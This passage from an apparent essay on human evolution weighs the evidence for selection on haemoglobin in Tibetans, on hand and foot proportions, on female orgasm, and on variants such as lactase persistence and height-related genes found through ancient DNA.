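Beall and her colleagues have also looked for current selection. For *Ethnically Tibetan women in Nepal with low hemoglobin concentration have better reproductive outcomes* (2017), Cho, Basnyat and colleagues interviewed 1,006 women aged 39 or over who lived at 3,000 to 4,100 metres. The women averaged 5.4 live births, and an average of 4.0 children survived to age 15. The team used a finger sensor to measure haemoglobin and oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen.

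Social circumstances had large effects. Women in the richest households averaged 6.5 pregnancies and those in the poorest 4.4. Haemoglobin did not vary with wealth or marriage, however, so these cannot explain its connection with the outcome of pregnancies:

| Outcome of the woman's pregnancies | Women | Average haemoglobin (g/L) |
|---|---|---|
| All ended in live births | 720 | 137 |
| Some did | 208 | 142 |
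| None did | 6 | 147 |

In the regression, an extra 10 g/L lowered the odds that a pregnancy would end in a live birth by about 21 percent. Since roughly 96 percent of pregnancies succeeded, the probability of a live birth fell by about one percentage point.

Cho and colleagues regard the result as strong support for selection against high haemoglobin. But neither haemoglobin nor saturation appeared in their final models of the number of pregnancies, live births or surviving children. The number of births is a closer measure of fitness than the success rate of each pregnancy. Women who lost a pregnancy tended to conceive again sooner, which may have made up for much of the loss. *Detecting past and ongoing natural selection among ethnically Tibetan women* found the same link between haemoglobin and pregnancy outcomes, but it studied the same women, so it is not a replication.

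For *Higher oxygen content and transport characterize high-altitude ethnic Tibetan women*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2024) returned to one district in 2019 and examined 417 of these women, who were then aged 46 to 86 and had averaged 5.2 live births. Starting from 50 possible predictors, the team modelled the number of births for the 364 women with complete data. They chose not to use Lande and Arnold's method because their own model fitted better, so they report no selection gradients to compare with those of other studies.

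In Ye and colleagues' model, the length of a woman's marriage and her age at first birth were the strongest predictors of how many births she had. Among the physiological traits, the model predicted the most births at a haemoglobin concentration of 134 g/L, close to the most common value, and more births at higher oxygen saturation. Ye and colleagues infer that selection is stabilising haemoglobin concentration and increasing oxygen saturation.

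The evidence for both claims is modest. The haemoglobin curve falls about 13 times as steeply below 134 g/L as above it. The study therefore suggests that low haemoglobin goes with fewer births, but it barely supports a link between high haemoglobin and fewer births, which is the link that would explain the difference between Tibetans and Andeans. The p-value for haemoglobin is 0.039, which is weak after a search through 50 predictors, and the paper does not list saturation among its significant terms. However, an older study supports the claim about saturation, since women inferred to carry genes for higher saturation had more surviving children.

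Results also depend on which variables the model includes. Among 407 women from the same district, those with larger lungs and lower blood pressure in the lung arteries had more births, according to Beall's abstract in *The 6th International Leh Symposium*. The 2024 model showed no such effect of lung traits.

Both studies also measured women after they had had most or all of their children, so childbearing may have changed the traits. Ye and colleagues separately analysed 53 women who had not had full heart and breathing tests. The ten with the highest diastolic blood pressure averaged eight births, more than any other group. Repeated pregnancies may have caused the high blood pressure, so nobody concludes that selection favours it. Pregnancies also use up iron, which could lower haemoglobin in women who have had many children, though Ye and colleagues found that the women's levels were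 mostly stable between 2012 and 2019. Neither study covers women who died young or selection on men.

### Whether low haemoglobin was itself favoured

Even if selection spread the *EPAS1* variant, its effect on haemoglobin may not have been the reason. The factor that *EPAS1* helps to build regulates hundreds of other genes. Storz also points out that haemoglobin is part of a feedback loop. If a change in the lungs, heart or blood vessels brought more oxygen to the kidney, the kidney would release less erythropoietin and haemoglobin would fall, even if the kidney's response to oxygen had not changed. Low haemoglobin would then be a byproduct of better oxygen delivery.

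Those who think selection favoured low haemoglobin directly can point to the harm that thick blood does, and to other species. Highland birds and mammals typically have haemoglobin concentrations in the same range as their lowland relatives at sea level. *Evolutionary adaptations generally reverse phenotypic plasticity to restore ancestral phenotypes* reports that Tibetan cattle have also largely lost the rise in red cells. This pattern is good evidence that selection at altitude tends to result in haemoglobin that isn't raised, but better oxygen delivery would have the same result in each species even if selection did not favour low haemoglobin directly.

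Among 21 Tibetan men at 4,200 metres, those with less haemoglobin could use more oxygen during hard exercise. Their hearts also pumped more blood, and their muscles took up oxygen more easily. Low haemoglobin may have improved blood flow, or good oxygen delivery may have kept haemoglobin low. The results for births are ambiguous in the same way, because poor oxygen delivery could both raise a woman's haemoglobin and cause her to lose more pregnancies.

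Several findings point to traits other than haemoglobin. In deer mice, a highland variant of *EPAS1* is associated with a faster heart rate in thin air but has no detectable effect on haemoglobin. Mice given the Tibetan version of *EGLN1* breathe harder when oxygen is low. Altitude reduces birth weight less in Tibetan babies than in Han babies, and *Human adaptation to the hypoxia of high altitude* links this to greater blood flow to the womb, not to the mother's haemoglobin. No variant in or near *EPAS1* or *EGLN1* had a detectable effect on births among the roughly 1,000 women in Nepal, although the study could have missed a small effect.

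The evidence that selection acted on *EPAS1* is much stronger than the evidence that it did so because of the gene's effect on haemoglobin. The most direct test of that explanation is to change haemoglobin concentration alone. Such tests in lowlanders during exercise have not shown that a lower concentration helps, but they provide little evidence about Tibetans or pregnancy.

### Testing whether acclimatisation is beneficial

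Physiologists long assumed that when a body adjusts to new conditions, the adjustment helps it in those conditions, an idea now called the beneficial acclimatisation hypothesis. In 1994 Armand Leroi, Albert Bennett and Richard Lenski tested it in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They kept some bacteria at 32 °C and others at 41.5 °C until they had acclimatised, then made the two groups compete at each temperature. The two strains differed in a harmless marker, which let the researchers count each group's descendants.

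The hypothesis predicts that each group of bacteria will outcompete the other at the temperature it is used to. The bacteria acclimatised to 32 °C won at that temperature, but they also won at 41.5 °C. Acclimatising to 41.5 °C had made the other group worse at competing there, although it helped them survive a brief exposure to 50 °C. An experimenter who had tested only survival at 50 °C, or only competition at 32 °C, would have thought the hypothesis was confirmed.

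Later researchers, including Raymond Huey, proposed testing the hypothesis against specific alternatives, such as the idea that individuals raised at a moderate temperature do best at every temperature. *Phenotypic plasticity in blood oxygen transport* still treats it as an open question whether any given response to altitude is adaptive.

Acclimatisation to altitude has several parts, and each needs its own test. Breathing harder clearly helps in the first days, because it brings more oxygen into the lungs. The narrowing of blood vessels throughout the lungs does harm. An equivalent of the bacterial experiment for red cells would compare people with and without the extra cells, at both low and high altitude, with everything else unchanged. Researchers can remove or add blood to test the effect on exercise, but they could not ethically do so to test the effect on how many children people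 have.

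## Evidence from development

Male nipples are the usual example of a trait that selection favoured in one sex but that both sexes have. Embryos of both sexes start with the same body plan, and nipples begin to form at about six weeks, before a male embryo makes enough testosterone to develop differently. Selection has preserved the process that builds nipples because women need them to feed babies, and men get nipples from the same process.

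Biologists call body parts homologous if their similarity comes from a shared origin. A man's nipples are homologous to a woman's, and many of the same genes affect both. In 1980 Lande adapted his equation to such cases by treating a trait in women and the same trait in men as two traits that covary:

- change in women = ½ × (variance in women × β for women + B × β for men)
- change in men = ½ × (variance in men × β for men + B × β for women)

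B is the genetic covariance between the sexes, and the ½ is there because a child gets half its genes from each parent. Suppose both variances are 1, B is 0.9, and selection acts only on women, with a gradient of 0.4. The trait then increases by 0.2 in women and by 0.18 in men.

The sexes can develop differently even when they share a developmental process. Male mice have no nipples, because testosterone causes the tissue around the buds to destroy them before birth. Nipples are therefore not inevitable in male mammals. Men have probably kept theirs because nipples reduced fitness so little that there was hardly any selection against them.

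### Hands and feet

Hands and feet develop in much the same way. Compared with chimpanzees, humans have a sturdier thumb and shorter fingers, and a sturdier big toe and much shorter other toes. Anthropologists have often treated the hand traits as an adaptation for handling objects and the foot traits as a separate adaptation for walking upright.

In *Did human fingers and toes coevolve* (2010), Rolian, Lieberman and Hallgrimsson proposed that selection on the foot had changed both fingers and toes. They measured the hands and feet of humans and chimpanzees and found that matching parts, such as a finger and the corresponding toe, varied together more than the average pair of traits, and also more than parts of the same hand or foot. The link was especially strong in chimpanzees.

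The team then simulated selection on these traits in small steps. Fingers and toes evolved along nearly parallel paths, even when selection pushed them in opposite directions, like the arms and legs in the earlier example. The team also estimated that turning the digits of a chimpanzee-like ancestor into human ones would have required substantially stronger selection on the toes than on the fingers. Selection for walking could therefore have shortened the fingers as a side effect, and the resulting hand happened to be better at making tools. This fits the order of events, because hominins walked upright long before the earliest known stone tools.

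Rolian tested the idea again in *Re-evaluating the correlated evolution of human hands and feet using viability selection* (2024) by simulating a population with chimpanzee-like hands and feet. Individuals were more likely to survive if their feet were closer to those of modern humans. Their hands had no effect on survival but still evolved human-like proportions. When survival depended only on the hand, the foot also changed but did not become human-like. The simulation shows that selection on the foot would have been enough to produce human hand proportions, but it does not show that this happened.

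The case that changes in the feet drove changes in the hands is weakest for the thumb. *Deciphering the correlated evolutionary responses of the hands and feet in modern humans* (Arlegi, Pablos and Lorenzo, 2025) examined 38 hand and foot bones in each of 96 people. Its statistical model also supported this view, but the correlation between matching fingers and toes increased from the first digit to the fifth. The thumb, which matters most for gripping tools, is therefore less closely tied to the big toe than any other finger is to its matching toe.

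The way hands and feet develop in embryos may explain these correlations. In *Complex genetic architecture underlies human hand and foot evolution*, Okamoto, Senevirathne and colleagues (2025) studied cartilage from human embryos at two stages, when the skeleton of the hands and feet was taking shape. Gene activity was very similar in the hands and feet. Of the 60,150 stretches of regulatory DNA they identified, none was active in every hand tissue but no foot tissue, or the reverse.

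Their evidence that selection acted more strongly on the foot is mixed. Some kinds of DNA change found only in humans were more common in regions active in the foot, and others in regions active in the hand. Rolian, quoted in Pattison's *Evolution of human hands progressed feet-first*, says that the hand "kind of went along for the ride", which is too confident given this evidence.

All these reconstructions also depend on what the ancestor looked like. *The evolution of human and ape hand proportions* concludes that the human ratio of thumb to finger length has changed little since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees, and that chimpanzees evolved longer fingers separately. If so, there is much less change in the human hand to explain. In *Feet may be the key to hand evolution* (2010), the anatomist Robin Crompton raised a similar doubt about the 2010 study, suggesting that lowland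 gorillas might be a more interesting model for the ancestor. However, an analysis of the hand of *Ardipithecus ramidus*, an early hominin, found that it most resembled the hands of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans.

Even a strong developmental link between hands and feet can weaken. Bats' fingers became long enough to support wings while their toes stayed short. Selection on the human foot may therefore have started a change in the hand, which selection for handling tools later continued.

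### Byproduct and adaptive accounts of female orgasm

The same kind of explanation is much more controversial for female orgasm. The clitoris and the head of the penis grow from the same embryonic structure, the genital tubercle. Men's orgasms normally accompany ejaculation, which is necessary for conception without medical help, but women can conceive without an orgasm.

In 1979 the anthropologist Donald Symons suggested that female mammals may be able to have orgasms because orgasm is adaptive for males. Gould later made the comparison with male nipples explicit. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd defended this byproduct account in *The Case of the Female Orgasm* (2005), after reviewing the adaptive explanations and finding good evidence for none of them. Lee argues in *Homology, female orgasm and the forgotten argument of Donald Symons* (2013) that later writers misread Symons, who meant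 a different explanation, but the account's merits don't depend on who first proposed it.

Basanta and Nuño de la Rosa (2022), in *The female orgasm and the homology concept in evolutionary biology*, describe several adaptive accounts:

- Orgasm leaves a woman tired enough to stay lying down, which helps her retain sperm.
- Contractions of the womb during orgasm draw sperm inwards, an idea known as "upsuck".
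- Orgasm strengthens the bond between a couple, who then stay together to raise children.
- Women have orgasms more easily with some men than with others, which helps them choose good partners.

According to Basanta and Nuño de la Rosa, current evidence suggests that female orgasm plays no role in moving sperm. A difficulty for the bonding account is that women do not reliably reach orgasm from intercourse alone. Lloyd made a related objection to the sperm accounts. Women are spread fairly evenly from those who never have orgasms during intercourse to those who always do, whereas selection for a single useful response might be expected to make it more uniform.

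The anthropologist David Puts replies that how often women have orgasms is a poor guide to how many are capable of them. Between 90 and 95 percent of Western women report having had one, and about 70 percent of the variation in how often women have them during intercourse comes from differences in environment and measurement error. A widespread capacity is consistent with an adaptation, but it doesn't count against a byproduct, because byproducts such as men's nipples can also be universal.

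The partner-choice account predicts more specifically that a woman's rate of orgasm will vary with her partner's qualities. Sherlock, Sidari and colleagues (2016), in *Testing the mate-choice hypothesis of the female orgasm*, surveyed 103 women about their partners' characteristics and what the couple did during sex. The questions about sex matter because a considerate partner may simply be better at giving pleasure, which would produce a difference between partners even if selection had never favoured orgasm as a way of choosing between them.

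Two large studies looked for genetic links that adaptive accounts might predict. *No direct relationship between human female orgasm rate and number of offspring* (Zietsch and Santtila, 2013) used data on more than 8,000 female twins and sisters. Women who had more orgasms had very slightly more children, but controlling for relationship length and how often the couple had sex removed the link. Genes influenced both orgasm rate and number of children, but the two were not genetically correlated. *Female orgasm rates are largely independent of other traits* (Zietsch, Miller and colleagues, 2011) also found no significant genetic correlations between women's orgasm rates and the other traits examined.

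These results make it unlikely that selection is now increasing women's orgasm rates. They are weaker evidence about the past, because contraception has changed how sex relates to number of children, and even an adaptation can have a selection gradient of zero.

### The twin study of the byproduct account

In 2011, Brendan Zietsch and Pekka Santtila also tested the byproduct account of female orgasm. They reasoned that if selection on men maintains orgasm in women, some of the same genes should affect how easily both sexes reach orgasm. A woman whose brother reaches orgasm easily should then tend to do so herself.

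Zietsch and Santtila used questionnaires from about 10,000 Finnish twins and siblings. The Dish's *The Origins Of The Orgasm* (2011) gives the sample as 2,287 same-sex pairs and 1,803 opposite-sex pairs. Same-sex siblings gave similar answers about orgasm, partly for genetic reasons, but brothers' and sisters' answers were not significantly correlated. Zietsch and Santtila concluded that different genes affect orgasm in men and women, and that selection on men has little effect on women's orgasms.

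The sample was large enough for this result to be informative. If shared upbringing has no effect, the expected correlation between a brother and a sister is:

½ × √(heritability in men × heritability in women) × genetic correlation between the sexes

If the heritability were 0.3 in both sexes and exactly the same genes were responsible, the correlation would be 0.15. With 1,803 pairs, the margin of error is about 0.05, so the study should have detected it. If the genetic correlation were 0.2, the correlation between pairs would be only 0.03, which the study could easily have missed.

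Comparing the sexes was not straightforward, however. Men and women answered different questions, as Science 2.0 pointed out, and men varied less. The Dish's *The Origins Of The Orgasm, Ctd* (2011) quotes the biologist P. Z. Myers, who noted that 1.9 percent of the men said they never reached orgasm through intercourse, while 12 percent of the women said they had rarely or never had an orgasm in the previous four weeks. If nearly all men score close to the maximum, the scale will hide most of the genetic differences between them.

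Myers's main objection would apply even with perfect measurements. He argues in *Zietsch replies* (2011) that selection has made the male response robust by tying its development to a strong cue, testosterone. On the byproduct account, women use the same genetic machinery but mostly lack the cue, so their response is weaker and more sensitive to circumstances. Myers recounts in *Can I add “Published Authority on the Female Orgasm” to my CV* (2012) that Lloyd thought his arguments strong enough to include in a formal reply. Lloyd and Myers published it with the psychologist Kim Wallen in 2012, and maintained that the twin study was not evidence against the byproduct account.

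A twin study measures what makes people differ, whereas the byproduct account is about why women have orgasms at all. The genes that make some women's nipples larger than others' might have no effect on men, and men would still have nipples because both sexes share the developmental process that forms them. Similarly, men and women could share the mechanism for orgasm while different genes adjust it in each sex.

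Zietsch replied that, under Lloyd's theory, selection on men also maintains female orgasm today, and that selection can act only on genetic variation. But a mutation that disabled the shared mechanism would make men less likely to have children, so selection would keep it rare. Rare mutations contribute little to the correlation between brothers and sisters, even though removing them would preserve orgasm in both sexes. The twin study is therefore evidence against the idea that selection on men controls how easily women reach orgasm, but only very weak evidence against the idea that it explains why women can reach orgasm at all.

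### A reflex that may once have triggered ovulation

The evolutionary biologists Mihaela Pavlicev and Günter Wagner compared women with other female mammals instead of with men. In rabbits, cats and camels, stimulation during mating sends signals to the brain, which triggers the release of hormones that make the ovaries release eggs. Women and other female apes release eggs on a regular cycle whether or not they have sex.

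In *The evolutionary origin of female orgasm* (2016), Pavlicev and Wagner propose that orgasm derives from the reflex that once triggered ovulation. Their main evidence comes from the family tree of mammals and from anatomy. The tree suggests that ovulation in response to mating came first and that some placental mammals later evolved regular cycles. In species that ovulate in response to mating, the external part of the clitoris is generally inside the vagina, where mating stimulates it. In species with regular cycles, it tends to be further away. Basanta and Nuño de la Rosa note that both changes happened several times independently, which makes the association less likely to be a coincidence. The association supports a past role for the clitoris in ovulation, but it is not direct evidence that human orgasm descends from that reflex.

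For a more direct test, Pavlicev, Zupan and colleagues (2019), in *An experimental test of the ovulatory homolog model of female orgasm*, gave rabbits fluoxetine (Prozac), an antidepressant that can inhibit orgasm in people. If female orgasm and the reflex that makes rabbits ovulate when they mate share an origin, the drug might also interfere with ovulation. After two weeks of daily doses, the rabbits mated, and the treated ones released 30 percent fewer eggs than the untreated ones.

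Fluoxetine might have affected the ovaries directly, so the team treated more rabbits and then triggered ovulation with a hormone injection, which bypasses the brain. This time the treated rabbits released only 8 percent fewer eggs, a difference that was not statistically significant. The team concluded that the drug had acted mainly through the brain.

The experiment was small, with 12 treated rabbits and 9 untreated ones in its first part, as Neuroskeptic points out in *A Frank Look at Female Orgasms and Rabbits*. The treated rabbits received one of two doses. Neither dose had a significant effect by itself, and the lower one appeared to have the larger effect. The team could not detect the drug in the rabbits' blood at the end, which makes the result harder to interpret, although rabbits may break the drug down quickly.

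A larger experiment with the same result would not rule out other explanations. Fluoxetine changes the action of serotonin, which has many roles in the brain, so it could disrupt both human orgasm and rabbit ovulation even if the two had separate origins. Julie Bakker, who studies ovulation in ferrets, told Scientific American (*Can Rabbits Help Unravel the Mystery of Female Orgasm?*, 2019) that the reduction in ovulation was marginal and that rabbits do not have orgasms. Wagner and Pavlicev reply that only the hormonal reflex can be compared between species, not the feeling of pleasure. Puts and Lloyd, who disagree about much else, both praised the experiment in the Yale Daily News.

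The accounts differ in what they say selection built:

| Account | What selection favoured | What female orgasm would be now |
|---|---|---|
| Byproduct | Orgasm in males | A byproduct |
| Bonding or partner choice | That effect in women | An adaptation |
| Ovulation reflex | Releasing eggs after mating, in early mammals | A vestige, or an exaptation if it has gained a use |

If Pavlicev and Wagner are right, selection once favoured the orgasm reflex in females because it triggered ovulation, which no longer depends on it. Female orgasm would then be neither simply a byproduct of male orgasm nor an adaptation for its present role. Pavlicev and Wagner also argue that the reflex is too complex to be an accident. Its complexity is good evidence that selection built it but, as their own account illustrates, not that selection built it for any purpose it serves today.

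Their proposal does not explain why the response has lasted so long since ovulation stopped depending on it. Selection on the mechanisms that women share with men could have preserved it, or the response could have gained a new benefit. The byproduct and adaptive accounts may therefore each describe a later stage of the same history.

### Selection after a shared origin

In 1981 the primatologist Sarah Hrdy objected to the byproduct account, arguing that selection on males cannot explain the size, position and nerve supply of the clitoris. A shared embryonic origin explains why both sexes have the organ, but selection can still modify it separately in each sex. One brain-imaging study found that the pituitary gland became active during women's orgasms but not during men's ejaculation. This difference might reflect later selection on women, a remnant of the ovulation reflex, or a side effect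 of other hormonal differences between the sexes.

Wallen and Lloyd tried to test for selection by comparing how much the clitoris and penis vary in length. They found that the clitoris varies more, as they would expect if selection had not kept its length close to an optimum. The biologist Vincent Lynch replied that overall variability in size did not differ significantly between the two organs. Either result would be weak evidence about orgasm, which depends on nerves and hormones as well as organ size.

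In *Evolution of female orgasm*, Puts and Khytam Dawood discuss Lloyd's definition of adaptation, which requires evidence that selection modified a trait in specific ways to make it better at a particular task. Lloyd insists that she does not oppose adaptive accounts and has proposed ways to test them, including the idea that orgasm helps move sperm. To make a convincing case for later selection, researchers would need to identify a feature of the female response that differs from its counterpart in men and in other female mammals, and show that changing it affects reproduction. Nobody has yet done this for orgasm.

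## Evidence from genomes and ancient DNA

When selection spreads a gene variant, it can leave traces in DNA that last for thousands of years. Geneticists look for these traces in living people, and they can also follow a variant's spread in DNA from ancient bones and teeth. This evidence can show that selection favoured a stretch of DNA, such as the one around *EPAS1* in Tibetans, but not which of its effects caused selection to favour it.

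### Signs of selection and what imitates them

One sign of selection is that a variant became common faster than drift could plausibly have carried it. If each copy of a variant raises fitness by a fraction s, the ratio of its copies to those of alternative variants grows by a factor of about 1 + s each generation. With s = 0.02, a variant that starts at 10 percent reaches about 45 percent after 100 generations, or roughly 2,800 years. Drift typically changes a frequency p by about √(p(1 − p)t / 2N) in t generations, where N is again the effective number of breeding individuals. With N = 10,000 and the same starting frequency, that is only about 2 percentage points in 100 generations.

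Another sign of selection is a long stretch of identical DNA around the variant. A new variant arises on a single chromosome, surrounded by that chromosome's DNA. Exchanges between paired chromosomes shorten the original stretch over time, and after t generations it extends, on average, about 100/t million bases (the "letters" of DNA) in each direction. In a population of 10,000, a neutral variant at 50 percent is about 28,000 generations old on average, which leaves fewer than 4,000 bases intact on each side. If selection carried a variant to 50 percent in 300 generations, about 330,000 bases would remain on each side. *Neolithic introgression of IL23R-related protection against chronic inflammatory bowel diseases* describes a test based on this difference and others that count rare variants. Tests that count rare variants can give the same result for a growing population as for selection.

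Other processes can imitate both signs:

- **Drift** is much stronger in small groups. With N = 1,000, the typical change in the example above would be nearly 7 percentage points. A variant carried by a few pioneers can also become common across a whole region as their descendants spread.
- **Migration** can change frequencies abruptly. If a variant makes up 10 percent of copies among farmers and 50 percent among incoming herders, and both groups contribute equally to the next generation, its frequency jumps to 30 percent without any selection. *Multiple-testing corrections in case-control studies using identity-by-descent segments* points out that population structure, meaning the division of a population into partly separate groups, can also increase the sharing of long stretches.
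- **Linkage** gives hitchhiking variants the same signs as the favoured one.

Drift and migration affect the whole genome, so geneticists can look for variants that changed more than the rest. This comparison is less useful for telling a favoured variant from its linked neighbours, because they change together.

### Digesting milk in adulthood

Babies make lactase, an enzyme that splits the milk sugar lactose into two smaller sugars that the gut can absorb. In most people, production falls after weaning. Undigested lactose then reaches the colon, where bacteria ferment it, often causing pain, bloating and diarrhoea. Some people keep making lactase as adults, a trait called lactase persistence.

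The main cause of lactase persistence in Europeans is a single-base change, from C to T, in the neighbouring gene *MCM6*, about 14,000 bases from the lactase gene. According to *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele*, one copy of the change is enough to prevent lactase production from declining after weaning.

*The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009) describes both signs of selection. The DNA around the variant is unusually well preserved, which indicates a recent origin and a fast rise, and the variant was very rare or absent in the first farmers of central Europe. In a larger collection of ancient DNA, the earliest known carrier lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, and the variant became reasonably common only by about 2000 BC. Its frequency is now about 75 percent in the British Isles and 26 percent in Mediterranean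 Europe. Estimates of its advantage range from just over 1 percent per generation, based on its spread in ancient DNA, to 3.7 percent, based on shared stretches of DNA in living people. Even the lowest estimate is far too high for selection to be mistaken for drift in a large population.

Lactase persistence also evolved more than once. Arab and African populations have other variants in the same small region that also maintain lactase production. These arose on copies of the chromosome with different nearby variants, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if each had spread by hitchhiking with a beneficial variant nearby. The evidence is therefore unusually good that there was selection *for* lactase persistence, not just selection *of* it.

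Why digesting lactose helped is harder to explain. Fresh milk must have been available, so selection may have been strongest where people used the most milk. Evershed and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, using fat that had soaked into ancient pots. Milk fat and body fat contain carbon isotopes in different proportions, so the team could tell which pots had held milk. They compiled 6,899 animal fat residues from 554 sites and estimated how common milk use was in each region and period. They then modelled the spread of the variant, first with selection that rose and fell with milk use, then with selection that was equally strong everywhere.

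The model based on milk use predicted the ancient DNA no better than the model with uniform selection, although simulations indicated that the method could have detected a link. Milk use was already widespread among Europe's first farmers, at a time when almost nobody had the variant.

The team also looked for present-day benefits of the variant in UK Biobank, a research database of about 500,000 British volunteers. About 92 percent of people without the variant mainly drank cow's milk, compared with 93 percent of those with it. The variant had no meaningful effect on mortality or number of children. This lack of effect is only weak evidence against past selection, since conditions have changed.

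Evershed and colleagues propose two ways in which conditions in prehistoric Europe might have made milk more dangerous to people who could not digest lactose. During a famine, people who had run out of other food would drink more fresh milk, and the resulting diarrhoea could kill someone who was already malnourished. In crowded settlements, where infections were common, milk could worsen fluid loss in people who were already ill. The team used fluctuations in population size as a proxy for famine and settlement density as a proxy for infection. The ancient DNA was 689 times more probable if selection varied with population fluctuations than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it varied with settlement density.

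These likelihood ratios are large, but they compare each model only with constant selection. Neither proxy measures hunger or disease, and anything else that varied in the same way would fit about as well. A model based on sunlight also beat constant selection, which supports an older idea that milk supplied calcium where weak sunshine left people short of vitamin D. Milk use may have failed to predict selection because fat in a pot does not show whether people drank fresh milk or made cheese, which contains much less lactose.

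Other researchers still favour nutritional explanations. Curtis (2023), in *Increased calorie gain from lactose digestion could contribute to selection*, points out that most people without lactase persistence can drink milk comfortably but cannot absorb its lactose directly, so persistence would give them more energy from the same amount of milk. *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* revives the calcium explanation, because genes related to vitamin D and skin colour show signs of selection in the same period as the lactase gene. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* suggests that selection was strongest where crops were hard to grow.

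More than one of these explanations could be true, since extra calories matter most in a famine. But milk drinking was evidently not enough by itself to make lactose tolerance common. Callaway (2022), in *How Humans’ Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, mentions the Mongolian steppe, where dairying is widespread although lactose tolerance has never been common. Adult lactase production is an adaptation for digesting lactose, but it is still unclear how digesting lactose improved survival or reproduction.

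### The mistake about height

Height depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so selection for height would slightly change the frequencies of many variants. Geneticists look for such changes with a polygenic score, which adds up a person's variants, weighted by each one's estimated effect on the trait. The estimates come from genome-wide association studies, which test variants one at a time for a statistical association with the trait in large samples of people.

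Starting in 2012, several papers reported that height scores rise from southern to northern Europe more steeply than drift could explain. Most relied on estimates from the GIANT consortium, which combined 79 studies of about 253,000 people. Height became the clearest human example of selection acting on many genes at once.

Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, recalculated the scores with four versions of estimates from UK Biobank, and the gradient from south to north disappeared in all of them. Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, independently found the same problem. Even the ranking of populations by score changed. A separate method had suggested that variants for tallness had recently spread within Britain, and that signal almost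 disappeared too. Both teams included scientists who had worked on the original claims.

The cause was population stratification, in which differences in ancestry within a sample distort the estimated effects of genes. If northern Europeans are taller partly because of their environment, any variant more common in the north will appear to increase height.

Suppose 1,000 variants have no effect on height but are each 5 percentage points more common in the north. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so if a study wrongly credits each copy of these variants with 0.02 centimetres, a polygenic score based on those estimates will predict that northerners are 1,000 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 2 centimetres taller. Random errors would largely cancel out, but these add up because they all point the same way, and each can be too small to notice. The effects estimated by GIANT and UK Biobank had a genetic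 correlation of 0.94, yet they led to opposite conclusions about selection.

Researchers knew about this danger and had checked the original result by comparing siblings. Siblings have the same ancestors, so differences between them should not reflect differences between north and south. One large sibling study reproduced the gradient, but the researchers later found that a computing error had left the effects of population structure in their published estimates. The corrected estimates showed no gradient.

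These findings do not rule out selection on height. Sohail and colleagues still found a difference between north and south, though a weaker one, when they used only the variants most firmly associated with height. But the case for strong selection had depended on thousands of less certain variants, which no longer support it.

### A test for steady trends

Researchers can use ancient DNA to track how the frequencies of genetic variants changed over time, but migration can change these frequencies as well as selection. Farmers from the Near East and later herders from the steppe changed the ancestry of Europeans. Some earlier studies treated later populations as mixtures of older ones and looked for variants whose frequencies did not fit the mixture.

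Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, who lived over a span of 18,000 years, and 6,438 modern people. They first predicted each variant's frequency from how genetically similar the people were to one another. They then tested whether the prediction improved if the variant had an advantage or disadvantage that was the same at all times and places. Migration can make a variant more common, but it should not produce a consistent trend over time among people of similar ancestry.

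The raw results were too extreme across the whole genome, so the usual statistical threshold would have let through many false positives. The team used association studies of living people to set a stricter one. Variants with stronger signs of selection were more likely to affect some measured trait, but the proportion that did so levelled off beyond a certain point. The team reasoned that if false positives were still common above that point, the proportion should have kept rising as the threshold became stricter. This evidence is indirect, but their simulations produced the pattern only when they included directional selection, which pushes a variant's frequency consistently up or down.

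The test identified 479 regions, each with an estimated probability of selection above 99 percent. Outside the HLA region, a dense group of immune genes, only 18 of the 38 regions that previous studies had reported as significant by their own standards passed the new test. Akbari and colleagues attribute most of the other 20 to population mixing that the earlier methods had not fully removed. Correcting for population structure also changed the result for height, whose score had a highly significant trend without the correction (p = 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹) and no significant trend with it (p = 0.21).

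Although the team found hundreds of favoured variants, it estimates that directional selection caused only about 2 percent of the changes in frequency. A rise in a variant's frequency is therefore weak evidence that selection favoured it.

The anthropologist John Hawks, whose team argued in 2007 that human evolution had sped up, welcomed the study. But he warns in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that a model that assumes constant selection will miss many variants whose advantage changed. The study's team did find some reversals when they examined shorter periods.

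Other scans have found fewer variants. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested 7,244 people from five parts of the world with other methods and found 31 significant signals. Akbari's group applied its own method to about 1,800 genomes from eastern Eurasia and found 40. Smaller samples probably explain much of the gap, but researchers have not yet confirmed most of the 479 regions with an independent method.

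### Harmful and useful side effects of favoured variants

Coeliac disease is an immune reaction to gluten that damages the gut. Its main genetic risk factor is a version of *HLA-DQB1*, one of the HLA genes that help the immune system recognise microbes. People with two copies of the variant that marks this version are about 19 times as susceptible to the disease. Akbari and colleagues found that the variant rose in frequency from about 0 to 20 percent in the past 4,000 years, with an advantage of 4.4 percent per generation. An advantage of that size can take a variant from about 1 in 2,000 copies to 1 in 5 over that period.

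The variant associated with coeliac disease probably spread because it protected people against some infection, with the disease as a harmful byproduct. The start of farming is unlikely to have caused this spread, because people in the region had been growing wheat for thousands of years before the variant began to spread rapidly. Selection may have acted on a neighbouring HLA gene instead of the coeliac variant, which would then have spread by hitchhiking, but the disease would still be a byproduct.

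Other variants in the study raise the same problem:

| Gene | Known effect of the variant today | Change in frequency | Difficulty in explaining the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CCR5* | Two copies give complete resistance to HIV | Rose from 2% to 8% between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago | HIV reached humans only in the twentieth century |
| *TYK2* | Two copies greatly increase the risk of tuberculosis | Rose from 0% to 9% by 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3% | Tuberculosis could explain the fall but not the rise |
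| *HFE* | Two copies can cause a harmful build-up of iron | Rose from 1% to 5% between 5,000 and 2,000 years ago | The benefit is unknown |
| *TCHH* | Straighter hair and more male baldness | Fell from 50% to 20% in 7,000 years | Either effect could have mattered, or neither |

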